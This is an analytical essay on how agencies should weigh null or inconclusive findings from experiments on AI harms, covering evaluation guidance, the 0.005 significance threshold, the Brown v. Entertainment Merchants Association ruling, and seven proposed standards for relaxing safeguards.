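The US Office of Evaluation Sciences' *Unexpected and Null Results Can Help Build Federal Evaluation Plans* is a short guide for agencies that test their own programmes. A third of the evaluations the office has completed with federal agencies produced null findings. The guide advises agencies to check whether the sample was large enough and whether staff carried out the programme as planned before concluding that the programme may not work. It also recommends that they plan their response to each possible result in advance. This would be useful for regulators, because an agency is harder to lobby after a null finding if it has already published what it will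 do.

OES's *Communicating evidence*, a set of working procedures that its staff may depart from, describes a two-step check. Evaluators first compare the minimum detectable effect with the smallest effect size of interest. If the minimum detectable effect is larger, they cannot claim there is no effect. If it is smaller, they lean towards "no meaningful effect" and then look at the confidence interval.

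The conclusion should rest on the confidence interval, even when the planned power looks adequate. In one of the office's examples, the planned minimum detectable effect is 0.5 percentage points, the smallest effect of interest is 1 point and the interval runs from −0.5 to +1.5. Anyone who relied on the planned power alone would wrongly conclude that the study had ruled out effects that matter, when the interval includes them. An interval that wide implies a minimum detectable effect of about 1.4 points, so the figure of 0.5 must have come from an over-optimistic plan.

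OES also has a one-sided check for harm, which it calls testing for toxicity. For example, if an agency wants a cheaper way to process applications, evaluators test whether the data rule out a meaningful fall in acceptances. If no fall is acceptable, OES suggests that evaluators might set the margin at zero. That would be unworkable for AI products, because a product would have to show a statistically significant reduction in harm to pass. A product with no effect would fail 95% of the time, however large the study.

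*STREAM (ChemBio)* sets out 28 criteria for how developers report automated tests of chemical and biological capabilities. For full marks, a developer must state which scores would count for or against a dangerous capability, and whether it chose them before running the test. In one model answer, the developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. The reasoning is that the test is easier than real laboratory work, so a model that fails the test would also fail at that work.

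This reasoning does not apply directly to experiments with people. A chatbot may make no difference on an easy task because people can do it without help, yet still help them with a hard one. But regulators could copy the requirement to say beforehand what result would count as ruling something out. They could also copy STREAM's approach to dangerous details, which lets developers give them to an independent body that vouches for them in the published report. A report can meet all 28 of STREAM's criteria and still describe a badly flawed test, so meeting them does not show that a model is safe.

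### The 0.005 threshold

The most detailed rules for experiments on AI and people are the 33 guidelines in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. Several would make null findings easier to interpret. Under these, researchers should state in the abstract whether they are testing for a difference, for equivalence or for non-inferiority. They should set a threshold for practical importance before the analysis, and report harms in both groups even when the difference is not significant. They should also list in advance the reasons the AI might have no effect, such as people not using it.

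The guidelines also recommend a significance level of 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for novel causal claims about AI. Early studies set precedents, so a false positive could mislead a young field for years. The table shows the effect of applying the stricter level to a study that has 80% power at the usual one. The probabilities of harm start from 10%.

| | Level of 0.05 | Level of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
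| Chance of a significant result if there is no effect | 5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of missing a real effect | 20% | 50% |
| Probability of harm after a significant result | 64% | 92% |
| Probability of harm after a null | 2.3% | 5.3% |

A stricter significance level makes a significant result much more convincing but a null result much less so. Suppose researchers test 100 AI tools, ten of which are harmful. Using the stricter level prevents about four false alarms but misses three more harmful tools. That is a reasonable trade if the two mistakes cost about the same, but a terrible one if a false alarm costs $10 million and each missed harm costs $490 million more than preventing it would have.

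A strict significance level for new claims suits some of them better than others. If a company claims that its tutor raises test scores, a false positive leads schools to waste money, so requiring stronger evidence protects them. If the claim is that a chatbot helps people make weapons, the same level protects the chatbot's developer but puts the public at risk, because a study is more likely to miss a real effect.

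Researchers need about 70% more people to restore 80% power at the stricter 0.005 level, and the guidelines recommend planning for that level. But the guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better benchmark exists. A study planned to detect an effect of 0.4 at the 0.005 level needs about 166 people per group, and it would miss a harm of 0.2 standard deviations five times in six. The guidelines allow a less strict level for direct replications and for registered studies with more than 1,000 people per group, but few uplift studies are that large.

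The guidelines treat p-values as a continuous measure of evidence and recommend considering equivalence tests for small effects, so an agency that copied only the 0.005 level would do worse than one that adopted the guidelines as a whole. The guidelines are also untested, and *Principles and Guidelines* calls for expert review and pilot testing before anyone uses the framework to inform governance decisions.

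### Weak evidence of harm in a US court

A regulator's rule may also have to survive in court, where the burden of proof can differ from the one a statistician or economist would choose. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court voted 7–2 to strike down a California law that banned the sale of violent video games to children. Because the law restricted speech based on its content, the majority applied strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Under that test, the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and "ambiguous proof will not suffice".

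California relied mainly on psychological studies. The majority objected that nearly all of them showed correlation rather than causation, and that the reported effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The researcher whose work California cited most had also admitted that cartoons, which California did not restrict, produced the same effects. California argued that a legislature may act on its own prediction when studies conflict. The majority replied that this was true only under a more lenient test for laws that do not target the content of speech.

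The court held only that California had not proved enough to restrict speech. It did not treat weak evidence of harm as evidence of safety, and the majority wrote of violent games, "Perhaps they do present a problem". Citing the case as a finding that games are harmless is the same mistake as reading "not significant" as "no effect".

Justice Alito agreed that the law was invalid, because he found its wording too vague, but he thought the majority was too confident about a new technology. He warned that some effects on society "will become apparent only with time" and that judges should not hastily dismiss legislators' judgment. The majority answered that the studies were about the new technology and still failed to show harm with enough certainty.

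If a court applied *Brown* to a law limiting what chatbots may say about politics, an inconclusive null would help whoever challenged the law. When AI persuaded people about as well as human campaigners did, a challenger could also have used the comparison with cartoons to ask why the law singled out AI. The 2026 experiments in which AI beat champion debaters weaken that argument. Small effects would still be a problem for the state, because the majority said that government "does not have a compelling interest in each marginal percentage point" of progress towards its goals. A judge might therefore be unpersuaded by a margin of half a point, even if it makes sense for an election of 100 million voters.

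*Brown* does not set the standard for every AI rule. A duty to report incidents or to secure a model's weights does not obviously restrict speech because of its message. The court sometimes applies a more lenient test even to rules about content. It did so in 2025 when it upheld age checks for online adult content, according to FIRE's *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association*, a page about *Brown* by an American free-speech organisation. An agency should therefore find out which test its rule would face before deciding how precise its evidence needs to be.

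### Seven proposed standards

The standards proposed below draw on the rules above and on the problems that came up in the AI cases. No agency has adopted them as a set. They apply to anyone who cites a null finding as a reason to reject, relax or drop a measure.

1. The study tests the question that the rule raises. If the rule is about whether AI messages change votes, a comparison between AI and human persuaders does not answer it.
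2. Someone with no stake in the result fixes the margin before the results are known. This will usually be the agency, after asking the people whom the harm or the rule would affect.
3. The confidence interval excludes the margin, at the harmful end for a claim of "no harm" and at the beneficial end for a claim of "no benefit".
4. The researchers show that the study could have found an effect. They report how much people used the AI, whether the control group used it too and whether the outcome had room to change.
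5. The AI model, the people and the period match the case that the agency is deciding. A critic who says that they do not match names the difference and says which way it would push the result.
6. The sponsor discloses every related study, finished or not, and the agency judges the combined evidence. An independent body can check any study that is too dangerous to publish in full.
7. The agency demands more when a mistake would be costly or hard to reverse.

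Without numbers, officials will apply the last standard by instinct. Suppose again that the agency initially estimates a 10% probability of harm and that its measure would prevent the harm completely. The table shows how much statistical power a study needs before a null finding would justify dropping the measure.

| Cost of the harm, as a multiple of the measure's cost | Power needed | Participants, compared with a study that has 80% power |
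|---|---|---|
| 20 | 55% | About half as many |
| 50 | 83% | 1.1 times as many |
| 200 | 96% | 1.7 times as many |
| 1,000 | 99% | 2.4 times as many |

When the harm grows from 50 to 1,000 times the cost of the measure, a study with the same margin needs only a little over twice as many participants, so the demand is less burdensome than it looks.

However, these figures assume that sampling error is the only source of error. If there is a 5% chance that the study could not have found an effect for some other reason, such as participants barely using the chatbot, it will miss a real harm nearly 5% of the time no matter how many people take part. That risk alone means a null result cannot justify removing a measure against a harm 200 times its cost. For the worst harms, a second study with a different design is therefore more useful than a larger first study.

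### Three grades of use

An agency also needs to say how it will use a null finding that meets only some of the standards. Three grades would cover most cases.

An agency gives a null finding no weight if the study addressed a different question, if its interval includes effects well beyond the margin, or if the study probably could not have detected an effect. The agency then decides as it would have without the study.

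A null finding is a reason to study the issue further, or to give it lower priority, if it rules out the largest effects of concern but not smaller ones that would still matter. The same applies if it rules out every effect that matters, but only for an older model or a different group of people. In either case, existing measures stay in place.

A null finding that meets all seven standards is a reason to relax or drop a measure. An agency that does so should set a review date, and bring the review forward if a clearly better model appears or many more people start using the product.

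The table applies these grades to the biology, tutoring, labelling, feed and developer cases.

| Null finding | Claim that someone might base on it | Main gap | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's attack-planning study, 2023 chatbots | Chatbots do not help people plan biological attacks | Twelve teams, an interval that includes a moderate gain, and chatbots that refused some requests | No weight |
| Laboratory trial of novices, mid-2025 models | AI does not greatly increase the number of novices who finish | Excludes a threefold rise but not a doubling, and newer models exist | Study further and keep safeguards |
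| Khan Academy with an AI tutor, first year | AI tutors do not help pupils who use them | Pupils seldom consulted the tutor | No weight |
| AI label on written arguments | Labels do not make AI arguments much less persuasive | The label called the AI an expert, and a plain label might work differently | Lower priority for labels as a defence against persuasion |
| AI label on written arguments | Labels do not help against deepfakes | The study tested text, and labels on images did reduce belief | No weight |
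| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Offering such a feed will not quickly make its users less polarised | Meta has changed its ranking since | Drop lower polarisation as a reason for requiring the option, with a review date |
| Chronological feed on Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Ending ranked feeds for everyone would not reduce polarisation | Everyone else's feed stayed ranked | No weight |
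| METR's follow-up with 47 new developers | AI coding tools do not save time | Developers held back jobs that they wanted AI for | No weight |

Grades apply to individual claims rather than whole studies. The Facebook and Instagram experiments, for example, are excellent evidence on one question and almost useless on another. The first-year result for Khan Academy provides little evidence about AI tutoring, but the upper end of its interval was only 0.09 standard deviations. A school district that needed a gain of 0.2 could reasonably have used that result to decide against buying the programme as the schools were then running it.

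The feed result gets the highest grade despite its age because a mistake would do little harm. Regulators can still require a chronological option for other reasons, such as user choice, and can return to the polarisation argument if a new experiment supports it. The same six-year gap would be unacceptable for a null finding about biological misuse. The choice of margin also matters little because the experiments were so precise.

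The grade for the labelling result is more debatable, because the result already counts strongly against an expensive scheme. But testing a plain "AI-generated" label first would cost little by comparison, since Gallegos and colleagues needed only 1,601 participants.

### Is the bar too high?

For ordinary harms, the seven standards are unlikely to create a permanent presumption of harm, though a developer could object that hardly any null finding will meet them all. Experiments with thousands of participants are common in research on persuasion and social media, and several have produced null findings that are precise enough. A study that falls short can still lower a risk's priority, and an agency can combine it with other studies.

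The objection has more force for catastrophic harms. Detecting a doubling of the success rate in the laboratory trial with 99% power would take about 760 people per group, ten times as many as took part. At the same cost per participant, that trial would cost about $19 million, and developers would have replaced the models before it finished. Some null findings of the necessary quality will therefore never be produced. Agencies considering whether to relax a safeguard will then have to rely on other evidence, such as how reliably it blocks dangerous requests or whether the model has the relevant knowledge. At least the measures hardest to drop under these standards are those that cost little relative to the harm.

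Another complaint is that the standards are one-sided, because a weak positive finding can justify restricting a product but a weak null finding cannot justify lifting the restriction. Positive findings should face matching tests. A study that reports harm should address the question the rule raises, name its main outcome in advance, come with a list of related studies and concern a model that people still use. If the rule is expensive, the whole confidence interval for the harm should lie above the smallest harm that would justify the rule, or the agency should show that the expected loss still exceeds the rule's cost.

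By these tests, the University of Maryland's finding that a course chatbot lowered grades carries no weight as evidence that AI tutoring harms learning, because so few students used the chatbot. Nor does METR's finding that AI slowed experienced developers in early 2025 carry any weight as evidence about today's tools. Agencies should apply the same kinds of tests to findings of harm and findings of no harm, but they can require different amounts of evidence for each, because missing an epidemic is a worse mistake than requiring a needless warning label.

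Whoever cites a null finding can do much of the work of applying these standards, which partly answers the most practical objection, that agencies lack the staff. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers a one-sentence template for reporting a result, covering the people and task, the kind of AI access, the estimate with its interval, the comparison and the period. For the laboratory trial, the sentence would be that the share of novices who finished changed by −1.4 percentage points (−9.9 to +6.9) with eight weeks of access to mid-2025 models, compared with internet access alone. An agency could require that sentence, the margin and a list of related studies from anyone who submits a null finding.

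An official with a calculator can then compare the interval with the margin in a few minutes, and many weak claims will fail this check. Setting margins and finding undisclosed studies take more expertise, which small agencies could share through a central office like OES. Until someone has checked a null finding, an agency should give it no weight and leave its decision as it was before the study. This gives people who cite the finding a reason to supply the details needed to check it.
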